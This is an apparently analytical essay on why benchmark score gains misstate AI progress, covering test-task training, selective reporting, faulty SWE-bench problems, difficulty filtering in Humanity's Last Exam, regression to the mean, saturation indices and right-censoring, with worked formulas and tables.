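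The crudest way to train a model for a benchmark is to copy the test questions into its training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues study a subtler way, which is to give the model practice at the kind of task in the test. They call this "training on the test task" and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between older and newer models.

They took 56 base models, meaning models that developers had not yet tuned for conversation, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to describe adding instructions and question-and-answer material to the main stage of training. The researchers then fitted this formula to the scores:

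score = β × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at the same amount of computation. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

Next, the researchers trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' advantage fell to half a percentage point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also found that training only the older models on practice questions reproduced a gap of about the original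 size.

Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from being better at multiple-choice tests, not necessarily from knowing more. MMLU usually shows the model four options and asks it to pick one. When the researchers removed the list and instead compared the probability the model gave each answer as a continuation of the question, the newer models' advantage shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally leave out the list, and newer models had no clear advantage on them. When the researchers rewrote their questions in MMLU's format, newer models led by 12 and 11 points.

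Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how far the newer models had raised the best score achievable with a given amount of computation. When all the models had equal practice, this improvement shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

The comparison doesn't show that five-sixths of AI progress is an illusion, because it holds computation fixed and so leaves out the gains from larger training runs, which were a big part of the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The models were also fairly small. The GSM8K result could also arise because practice on 600,000 mathematics problems taught every model some mathematics and so hid real differences that existed beforehand. The MMLU result is more convincing, because changing only the format removed the gap.

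A later experiment found the same pattern in small models trained to reason. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a mathematical base model with versions that other researchers had trained further. In published scores, those versions led by an average of 27 percentage points. Wang and Heckel then trained every model on one solved example and on the test's questions without their answers, rewarding responses that matched the model's own most common answer. The average gap almost vanished. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs, kept its lead, so familiarity with the task does not explain all of the gains.

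Checking for copied questions does not solve this problem. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for command-line work with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact copies, near-copies and similar meaning. Such a check can find leaked questions, but it is not meant to detect practice on the same kind of work, which the training tasks are designed to provide.

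The order in which models and benchmarks came out matters when comparing models across years. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, found that GPT-3-series and other models did better on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones, even after adjusting for difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months before MMLU appeared, so it could have trained GPT-4 for that benchmark but not GPT-3. Similarly, GPQA appeared eight months after GPT-4 and almost two years before GPT-5, so only GPT-5 could have benefited from the attention GPQA attracted.

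The percentage-point gain therefore probably overstates both leaps. Outsiders cannot estimate by how much, because OpenAI does not disclose enough about its training data. There is also no reason to assume that the overstatement was equal in the two periods.

### Choosing which results to publish

Developers also choose which scores to publish. Baack and colleagues think announcements probably don't cover all the tests that companies run internally. This selection can exaggerate progress even if nobody trains for a test. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor by an average of 5 points across 20 benchmarks, and the gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the five largest gains, they will average about 11 points. Researchers could estimate the real effect by comparing gains on benchmarks that developers report with gains on those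 they don't.

Companies can go further and write the benchmarks themselves. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had at least partly created and then used to evaluate its own models. More than half came out in 2025. Some of these benchmarks may be excellent, but their creators had unusual influence over the questions and the publicity.

Companies can also choose the conditions under which they test their models. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) noted that after several companies released models in the same week, the published scores made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look better at programming than OpenAI's GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie did not believe the ranking, because the companies had disclosed too little about their prompts, tools and methods for anyone to compare the scores properly.

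Independent testing removes some of this freedom, and Willison welcomed the February 2026 SWE-bench results because the companies had not produced them. When Ho and colleagues built their capability scale, they left out systems heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many programs developers have built around models to do well on SWE-bench Verified. Neither precaution helps much if a developer has trained a general-purpose model with the benchmark in mind.

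### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner version of SWE-bench, whose problems come from public software. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three checking each one, and kept 500. The benchmark became a standard part of model announcements, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

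OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty problems as one of two reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some automatic tests required details missing from the problem description, such as the name of a function, and so rejected working fixes.

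The 59.4% applies to problems chosen because a strong model had trouble with them, so it overstates the fault rate of the whole benchmark. But it still amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could solve those, the highest attainable score would be about 84%, only three points above the best model's score at the time. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

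The other reason is that models had been exposed to some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. On some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text. Such exposure can help a model pass a faulty test. One problem required a parameter that its description did not mention, and GPT-5.2 identified the parameter in its written reasoning from the software's later history. The experiment shows that the models had been exposed to the material, but it does not measure how many points this added to their scores.

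These faults matter most for small differences between recent models, where they can make the benchmark poor evidence of which model is better. They probably can't account for most of the rise from 2.8% for GPT-4 Turbo to 65% for GPT-5, so the benchmark can be good evidence of a large improvement over two years. OpenAI still holds that it gave a strong signal in its early days.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI, as a replacement. The benchmark also gained users outside the industry, such as the Center for AI Safety, whose *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* charts progress on it since GPT-4o. But the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's next audit found that this benchmark was faulty too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human supervision classified 27.4%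 of the 731 public problems as broken, while engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, less than five months after making it.

On either count, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken problems. Some had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, but lenient tests were the main fault in fewer than one problem in ten, too few to explain the whole score. The model must also have passed some problems with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions, either by guessing what the tests required or by already knowing it. Faulty problems can therefore raise a score as well as limit it, so lowering the maximum achievable score is not enough to correct for them.

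### Perceived progress and attention

A study of perceived progress can still use salient benchmarks, since people's impressions came partly from those results. Salient benchmarks also have practical advantages, because more models have been tested on them and people are more likely to look for mistakes in a test they rely on.

This defence implies that the result partly measures which subjects people pay attention to. Suppose a later model gains 60 points on every mathematics benchmark and 20 on every law benchmark. The average gain is 52 points if the five salient benchmarks include four on mathematics and one on law, but 36 if they include two on mathematics and three on law. Progress could therefore seem to speed up between two periods merely because people had become more interested in mathematics.

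Developers influence perceived progress both by promoting certain benchmarks and by training for them. If a company's mathematics scores impress people, those scores are a legitimate part of perceived progress, but they don't measure the leap in capabilities.

Salient benchmarks may not capture perceived progress very well either. GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 on the benchmarks Epoch AI chose, yet many people found it disappointing. Benchmark scores can show what evidence was available to the public, but finding out how much AI seemed to have improved would require asking people.

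## Choosing benchmarks the earlier model failed

Epoch AI preferred tests that the earlier model had struggled with, which would affect the result even if every benchmark were obscure and no developer had trained for any of them. Part of the effect comes from the shape of the score curve and would appear even if the scores involved no luck. The rest comes from luck, faulty questions and weaknesses peculiar to one model, which don't all change the gain in the same direction.

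### The largest gain a benchmark can show

Suppose a benchmark has a slope (α) of 1 and its difficulty lies exactly midway between two models. If the leap is L units, the earlier model's capability is L/2 below the benchmark's difficulty and the later model's is L/2 above it. The gain is then

σ(L/2) − σ(−L/2) = tanh(L/4)

The hyperbolic tangent function, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it. A leap of 2 units gives a gain of 46 percentage points, a leap of 4 gives 76 and a leap of 8 gives 96.

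This is the largest gain that a benchmark with this slope can show. A slightly harder test would shrink the gain because the later model would be closer to the steep middle of the curve, so its score would fall more than the earlier model's. A slightly easier test would also shrink the gain, because the earlier model would be closer to the middle and its score would rise more.

Doubling a small leap nearly doubles the largest possible gain on a benchmark, but doubling a large leap barely changes it. A leap of 16 units could produce a gain of at most 99.9 points, which is less than four points above the maximum for a leap of 8 units.

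For a benchmark with slope α, the largest possible gain from a leap of L is tanh(αL/4), so a steeper benchmark gets close to the limit with a smaller leap. In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a leap of 1.05 units. They set the unit of their scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a slope of 1. For this leap, the largest possible gain is 26 points on a benchmark with that slope and 78 points on one four times as steep.

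MMLU's difficulty happened to fall almost exactly midway between the abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4. After an adjustment for guessing, their scores of 44% and 86% become 25% and 81%. According to the formula, GPT-4 would have gained 42.3 raw points over GPT-3 on a test with the same slope and a difficulty exactly at the midpoint, and it gained 42 on MMLU. Critics who used MMLU to compare GPT-5's improvement with GPT-4's were therefore comparing it with nearly the largest gain GPT-4 could have made on such a test.

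### Measuring two leaps in a row

If three models have capabilities of 0, 4 and 8, the two leaps between them are equal. A benchmark with a difficulty of 2 is ideal for measuring the first leap. The models score 12%, 88% and 99.8% on it, so the first leap appears as a gain of 76 points and the second as a gain of about 12.

The table compares this with other choices. The old test is midway between the first and second models, and the new test is midway between the second and third. In the last column, the third model has a capability of 12 instead of 8, so the second leap is twice as large as the first.

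| Tests used | Gains if the leaps are 4 and 4 | Gains if the leaps are 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Old test for both leaps | 76 and 12 | 76 and 12 |
| New test for both leaps | 12 and 76 | 2 and 96 |
| Old test for the first leap, new test for the second | 76 and 76 | 76 and 96 |

The old test gives the same two numbers whether the second improvement was as large as the first or twice as large, so a reader who had only this test would see a sharp slowdown in both cases. The new test is wrong in the opposite direction. When the two improvements are equal, it makes progress appear to have sped up more than sixfold.

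Using a separate test for each leap avoids both mistakes but tends to make unequal leaps look alike. In the last column, the second leap is twice as large as the first, but its gain is only about a quarter larger. Even the ranking of the leaps is reliable only if the two tests have the same slope. If the first test had a slope of 2 and the second a slope of 0.5, the gains would be 96 and 76, and the smaller leap would look larger.

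A compromise would be a single test on which the middle model scored 50%. If the two leaps were equal, scores would rise by 48 points each time. But if the second leap were twice as large as the first, scores would rise by 48 points and then by 50.

Nobody can choose a benchmark whose difficulty is midway between two models' abilities before the second model exists. But if the leap between them turns out to be large, a benchmark on which the earlier model did badly will be close to that midpoint. A leap of 4 units produces the largest score gain on a test where the earlier model scored 12%, and a leap of 8 units does so on a test where it scored 2%. Selecting for low starting scores therefore favours tests that make large leaps look nearly as large as possible.

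### Regression to the mean

The examples so far have not involved luck. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions with four options each. It knows the answers to 500 and guesses the rest at random, so on average it gets 125 guesses right and misses 375 questions. A researcher who wants a harder test keeps only those 375.

The model scores 0% on the new test because the researcher chose only questions it had answered wrong. It had been guessing on these questions and was unlucky, so if it takes the test again and makes new guesses, it will score about 25%. Another model with exactly the same knowledge would also score about 25%, and anyone who compared that score with the first model's 0% would report a 25-point gain when there had been no improvement.

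A real improvement adds to this. Suppose a later model knows the same 500 answers plus 200 more, and also guesses when it doesn't know.

| Questions and scores compared | Earlier model | Later model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions | 62.5% | 77.5% | 15 |
| The 375 missed questions, with the earlier model's original score | 0% | 55% | 55 |
| The 375 missed questions, with the earlier model tested again | 25% | 55% | 30 |

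Of the 55 points in the second row, 25 come from regression to the mean and disappear when the researcher tests the earlier model again. The other 30 are a real improvement on the remaining questions, but they are twice the gain on the full test because the researcher removed the 500 questions that both models could answer, leaving a harder set than the original.

A real model's chance of success varies by degrees from question to question. Suppose instead that it is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. On the questions that the model misses once, its average chance of success on the next attempt is one in three. If the researcher keeps only questions that it misses k times in a row, the average chance is 1/(k + 2), or 17% after four misses. Stricter filtering therefore reduces the rebound but never eliminates it.

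The rebound is much smaller when someone chooses whole benchmarks, as Epoch AI did, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over many questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.3 × 0.7/198), or about 3.3 percentage points. If someone tested the model on ten such benchmarks and chose the one with the lowest score, that score would be about five points too low on average, which is small compared with gains of 40 points or more. Faulty test conditions can matter more than luck, as they did for the models that scored below the guessing level on GPQA Diamond because their answers were badly formatted.

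### BIG-Bench Hard

Some benchmarks consist of tasks that their makers chose because existing models had failed them. One is BIG-Bench Hard, which is drawn from the 204 tasks in BIG-bench. Its makers chose 23 tasks on which no language model had outperformed the average human rater (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that they also excluded tasks that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human scores, and tasks that did not use multiple choice or exact answers.

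Luck probably had little influence on this selection, because the makers accepted or rejected whole tasks. A task on Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false statements), for example, has 250 questions, so if a model had a 60% chance of answering each correctly, the standard error of its score would be about three percentage points.

The human standard has a larger effect on how to read the scores, because a model can fall short of people and still score far above zero. If people averaged 90% on a task, a model with 85% would also have counted as failing. "Hard" in the benchmark's name therefore doesn't mean that models started at the bottom of the score curve. The Boolean task offers only two options per question, so a model that knows nothing will score about 50%, and a gain from 50% to 60% covers a fifth of the usable range.

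*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* adds that GPT-3, Google's PaLM and other models could not beat the average human rater when researchers asked them directly. A model that has to answer at once may fail a problem it could solve by writing out its reasoning first. Some early gains on these tasks could therefore come from better prompts, with no change in the model.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, published in February 2025, replaced each task in its predecessor with a harder one that tested similar abilities. It made each task harder until two strong reference models, one for general use and one specialised in reasoning, both scored below 70%.

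A cut-off of 70% is lenient. A model that starts at 65% can gain at most 35 points, whereas one that starts at 3% can gain 97. How strictly a benchmark's makers filter the tasks therefore affects how large later gains can look, apart from how much the models improve.

### The question filter of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built by filtering individual questions, where luck matters more than in choosing whole benchmarks. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, with $500,000 offered in prizes. Before an expert could submit a question, an automatic check tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. Every model had to answer incorrectly if the question had an exact answer, but one model could be right on a multiple-choice question, since it might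 have guessed.

The experts made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the check. Human reviewers then refined and selected questions, and the public test contains 2,500.

When Phan and colleagues tested the models again on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues had used all four models to filter the questions, so the scores would have been close to zero if models gave the same answers every time. They attribute the difference to noise in the models' answers. They add that the low scores are "partially by design" and that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

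*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in Nature, repeats this warning and notes that models did better on multiple-choice questions than on those with exact answers. This gap is consistent with some of the correct answers being lucky guesses.

About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, so a model that chose options at random and failed every other question could score up to 4.8%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that. The filter probably helps explain this, because the models were more likely to fail questions with a tempting wrong option. A later model could therefore gain as much as two points over GPT-4o by guessing alone.

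The later gain was much larger than two points. In the Nature paper, GPT-5 scores 25.3%, which is 22.6 points more than GPT-4o. Regression to the mean explains very little of that gain, because GPT-4o's 2.7% comes from a new test run after the filtering, not from the test used to filter the questions.

By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 55.5%, in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses only the exam's 2,158 questions without images. It has since moved the exam to a list of legacy tests and now uses a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond in its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

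On the score curve, going from 2.7% to 25.3% takes about 2.5/α units of capability, while going from 25.3% to 55.5% takes only 1.3/α, even though the second gain is larger in percentage points. The percentage-point gain on a test this hard can therefore understate how much a model has improved.

The estimate for the early rise, however, is sensitive to lucky answers. If they contributed two points to every score, GPT-4o would have scored about 0.7% without them, and the rise to GPT-5 would be 3.8/α units instead of 2.5/α. Phan and colleagues consider the models' true floor on the exam an open question. Until someone settles it, the exam can show that GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o, but not by how many units.

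A filter for difficult questions also selects questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong and the question passes. Fewer than one attempt in five passed, so even rare mistakes could become common in what remained. If 3% of the attempts had involved a question with a wrong answer key, and the models had failed all of these, such questions would have made up about 16% of those that passed.

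The human reviewers could not catch every such mistake. Phan and colleagues did not expect them to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Later audits estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public exam's answers, and with about 18% for a set of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement does not prove that an answer is wrong, and the organisers point out that some answers rest on research experience that is hard to check. But any wrong answers that remain reduce the measured gains of later models. This works against regression to the mean, which exaggerates gains.

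### Weak spots

Retesting the earlier model removes the effect of bad luck but not the effect of a lasting weakness. Suppose a model is good at most things but poor at reading clocks. It will fail a clock-reading test every time. If its successor can read clocks, the gain on that test will reflect both general progress and the repair of one defect.

This is easy to add to the score curve:

score = σ(α(C + w − D))

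The new term, w, is how much better or worse the model is at the subject of the test than its general capability would suggest. If α is 1 and general capability rises by 2 units, a well-placed test would normally show a gain of 46 points. If the earlier model also had a weakness of 2 units in the subject (w = −2) and the later model had none, the models would differ by 4 units on this test. The gain could then reach 76 points, 30 of them because the later model lacks the weakness.

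A researcher who looks for tests that the earlier model failed will tend to find subjects in which that model was unusually weak. The researcher isn't also looking for the later model's weaknesses, so the measured gain is biased upwards. Choosing tests that the later model failed would create the opposite bias. If someone chose GeoBench to measure the next Claude model's progress because earlier Claude models had done unusually badly on it, the result would depend heavily on how much Anthropic had improved the model's handling of images.

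Humanity's Last Exam provides a rough check on how large this effect is. If its questions had depended on weaknesses specific to the models used to filter them, similar models outside the filter should have done better. Grok 2 was not in the filter, but it scored 3.0%, no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were. On the questions without images, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model outside the filter, scored 8.5%, hardly more than the 7.8% scored by o1, a reasoning model in the filter.

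OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% on the same questions, and its lead over o1 probably comes mostly from its particular strength in mathematics. The filter could also have contributed, because Ho and colleagues rate o1 and o3-mini almost equal in general capability (2.28 and 2.29), but only o1 had helped to select the questions. A handicap from the filter should have shown up in most subjects, though, and o3-mini's lead came mainly from physics and from mathematics, where it scored 18.6% against o1's 7.4%. In chemistry and the humanities, o1 did better. These comparisons suggest that the filter lowered the scores of the models used in it by a few points at most.

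Phan and colleagues warned reviewers that a question models failed might be merely "adversarial" and not test advanced knowledge. This was one reason they used two rounds of human review. But their instructions still let reviewers accept a question below graduate level if the models had failed it.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard had a similar problem. For one task, it first tried longer expressions with many more clauses, but a reference model did well however many were added. It had to make the task difficult in some other way, and whatever it kept had to be hard for at least one of the two reference models. To limit those models' influence, it mostly used them only to measure how difficult a task was.

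Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for weak spots when building a more recent benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam*. They wanted to measure how reliably models handle elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They started with social media posts that showed leading models making silly mistakes, then wrote new questions and kept those on which at least one of five models erred at least once in four attempts. Each question also had to be simple and relatable, and a failure on it had to be shocking.

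The best five models nevertheless answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. One reason is that a question qualified if any of the five models got it wrong once in four attempts, which gave it 20 chances to produce an error. If every model answered a question correctly 97% of the time, the question would still have a 46% chance of qualifying (1 − 0.97²⁰). In Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, a single correct answer was enough for rejection on most questions. Although both exams consist of questions that models failed, Humanity's Last Exam left almost the whole score range for gains on single attempts, compared with 2 to 4 percentage points here.

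Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception, so a developer who fixed only its model's visual perception might remove most of its errors. The exam would measure that improvement well, but it would be a poor measure of progress in, say, law or programming. Kelly and colleagues are mainly interested in consistency and don't offer the exam as a general measure of progress. The best five models' average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed repeatedly on four related versions of a question.

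Fixing a weakness is still progress. People who need a model to read charts will care a great deal if it stops misreading them, and a study of perceived progress could reasonably give extra weight to failures that everyone has seen. But it is a mistake to assume that the model improved as much everywhere else.

### Headroom and comparability

An obvious defence of choosing tests that the earlier model failed is that a test can't measure improvement if the earlier model already scores near the maximum. Ho and colleagues point out that o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly every WinoGrande question right, so their scores could not show which model was better.

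This is a good reason to exclude saturated tests. But a test can leave plenty of room for improvement even if the earlier model didn't fail it, and a test that is too hard is as uninformative as one that is too easy. Ho and colleagues give the example of the first GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath even though GPT-2 was much more capable.

Headroom also doesn't make gains comparable between periods. With a slope of 1, each additional unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. The table shows the gains from three sizes of leap, depending on where the earlier model started.

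| Earlier model's score | Gain from a leap of 2 | Gain from a leap of 4 | Gain from a leap of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 35 | 96 |
| 10% | 35 | 76 | 90 |
| 30% | 46 | 66 | 70 |
| 50% | 38 | 48 | 50 |

All four tests leave room for a gain of at least 50 points, but an improvement of 4 units can raise the score by anywhere from 35 to 76 points, depending on where it starts. An improvement of 4 units from a score of 10% raises the score more than an improvement of 8 units from 30%. If scores started at 10% on the test for one period and at 30% on the test for the next, progress could appear to slow even if it had doubled.

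Dividing each gain by the available headroom does not solve the problem. From a starting score of 10%, a leap of 4 uses up 84% of the headroom and a leap of 8 uses up 99.7%. From 50%, they use up 96% and 99.9%. The leap of 8 still looks only slightly larger than the leap of 4, and the same leap of 4 looks larger on the easier test.

Matching the starting scores would help more. If the earlier model scored 10% on the test for each period and the tests were equally steep, the larger leap would always produce the larger gain. The ratio between the gains would still be wrong, since leaps of 4 and 8 would produce gains of 76 and 90 points. Epoch AI's requirement that the earlier model had struggled tends to make both starting scores low, but it does not make them equal, and we still don't know how steep the tests are.

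## Benchmarks that drop out and benchmarks not yet solved

The benchmarks that people can choose from change every year. Developers stop reporting scores on tests that their models have solved, so models released years apart seldom have reported scores on the same test. New tests attract attention because current models fail them, so AI looks far from competent on the newest tests no matter how much it has improved. This turnover also makes it hard to check the popular claim that models are solving benchmarks faster and faster.

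### Solved benchmarks drop out

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported for their models on 52 benchmarks. Once a company's models did well on a benchmark, the company tended to use it less or not at all for later models. The benchmarks a company used could change even between a model and its direct successor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls this changing set of informative tests a "moving battery" and notes that it complicates comparisons over time.

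Dropping a solved test makes sense for a company that wants to compare its new model with current rivals. But anyone comparing models across years is then left with old tests, where scores are too close to the maximum to show most of a second large improvement, and new tests that nobody ran on the older model. Ho and colleagues developed their stitched scale to address this problem.

Annual reviews of AI progress drop benchmarks too. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, a member of the steering committee for Stanford University's annual AI Index, said that the team had analysed some 50 benchmarks and included just over 20 in the report. It left some out because they had shown so little progress. On ImageNet, an image recognition test, the best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022.

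Suppose a review covers 50 benchmarks, and scores rose by 10 points on 20 of them and by 0.1 on the other 30. The average gain is about 4 points across all 50, but 10 if the review leaves out the 30 flat ones. Which average is more misleading depends on why those scores were flat. Leaving them out is reasonable if models were already near the maximum score, because the tests could not have registered much improvement. But it would hide a lack of progress if models had stalled halfway.

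### New benchmarks start with low scores

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends making new benchmarks hard enough that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch. It also cites Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, who suggests aiming for "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models would still score zero if they became three times better.

If benchmark makers follow this advice, the first scores on a new test mainly reflect how hard they made it. When Humanity's Last Exam came out, the best model scored 13.4%, according to Understanding AI. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles released in 2025, the best models started below 5% (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*). On its successor, ARC-AGI-3, they started below 1% in March 2026. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen to 44.7% by early 2026, but someone who saw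 only the first scores on these tests might think that models were getting worse.

A benchmark's lifetime depends on its difficulty as well as on the speed of progress, because models start with lower scores on harder benchmarks. On the score curve, a model needs to gain about 5.1/α units of capability to go from 10% to 95%, but about 9.9/α to go from 0.1% to 95%. If models improve at a constant rate, a benchmark that starts at 0.1% will last nearly twice as long as an equally steep one that starts at 10%.

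### How many benchmarks are saturated

To measure how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added some that were widely cited or filled gaps in the sample, for a total of 60.

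For each benchmark, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by the gap's standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if the index is at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Saturation was high in 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%), and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

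Models had not necessarily solved these 29 benchmarks, because the study uses the best score so far as its estimate of a benchmark's ceiling, so every benchmark counts as being near its ceiling. For a test with 2,500 questions, the index is 0.84 if the top five models score between 93% and 95%, and 0.77 if they score between 3% and 5%. A test that every model fails would therefore also count as highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low.

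They also examined which features of a benchmark go with less saturation.

| Feature | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| More questions | Less saturation | Partly built into the index |
| Experts, not crowd workers, wrote the questions | Less saturation at similar ages | Crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average |
| Private test questions | No clear difference | Fewer than ten benchmarks were private |
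| Open-ended answers | No clear difference | A snapshot, though the two groups were of similar age |
| Several languages | No clear advantage after considering age | Averaged 33 months old, against 49 for English-only tests |
| Questions built from templates | No significant difference | Only 14 benchmarks used templates |

The result for private questions is the most surprising, because secrecy should stop developers from training on them. However, developers can still train models on the same kind of task, and models can still reach the ceiling through real improvement. The study also included so few private benchmarks that it could have missed a moderate benefit from secrecy.

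Larger tests have an advantage partly because more questions reduce the standard error, so the same gap in scores gives a lower index. If the top five models score between 93% and 95%, the index is 0.95 on a test with 250 questions and 0.57 on one with 25,000. Both figures use the study's method of treating a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which is meant to limit the influence of test size. A larger test can distinguish between models for longer, but models do not necessarily take longer to master its tasks.

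About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included the other features, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The difference between age groups may be small partly because a benchmark had to appear in several recent reports to enter the main sample. This rule would have excluded many benchmarks that models had solved before 2022, as well as benchmarks that developers adopted and dropped within a few months.

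### Do models solve benchmarks faster than they used to?

Many writers say that models are solving benchmarks faster than they used to. *Dynatask* (2022) describes benchmarks as saturating "with increasing speed", and *Quo Vadis?* (2026) treats the turnover of benchmarks as "an indirect indicator of accelerating AI capabilities". Writers often support the claim by charting how long models took to solve each benchmark. A chart that leaves out unsolved benchmarks will show solving times getting shorter even when they are not.

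Suppose researchers release five tests at the end of every year from 2021 to 2025. In each group, models solve one test after one year, one after two, and so on up to five, so the average solving time is always three years. At the end of 2026, someone charts the solved tests.

| Tests released in | Solving times on the chart (years) | Average | Tests still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 0 |
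| 2022 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The average time models take to solve a test falls from three years to one, although progress has not sped up. The chart includes only solved tests, so a test from 2025 can appear only if models solved it within a year. The harder tests from 2025 will appear in later editions, raising the average for that year to three.

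Statisticians call this problem right-censoring. It arises when observation stops before an event happens, so the waiting time is known only to exceed some minimum. Computer scientists face it when they stop a slow program before it finishes. *SATzilla* (2011), which describes a system for choosing between such programs, uses the time an unfinished run has already taken as a lower bound on its full running time. The alternatives are to drop unfinished runs or to pretend they finished when the researcher stopped them. In the example above, dropping the unsolved tests gives an average of 2.3 years, and pretending that models solved them at the end of 2026 gives 2.2, both well below the true average of three.

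Survival analysis corrects the error by keeping unsolved tests in the data for as long as anyone has observed them. Its best-known tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Too much information* (2022) uses to study how long programs take to solve logic problems. At each age, it takes the tests that were still unsolved and under observation just before that age, and calculates the fraction that remained unsolved afterwards. It then multiplies these fractions together:

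S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), for all ages tᵢ up to t

Here nᵢ is the number of tests still under observation and unsolved just before age tᵢ, dᵢ is the number that models solve at that age, and S(t) is the estimated share of tests that last longer than t. In the example, the calculation goes as follows.

| Age in years | Unsolved tests observed to this age (n) | Solved at this age (d) | Estimated share still unsolved |
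|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 60% |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

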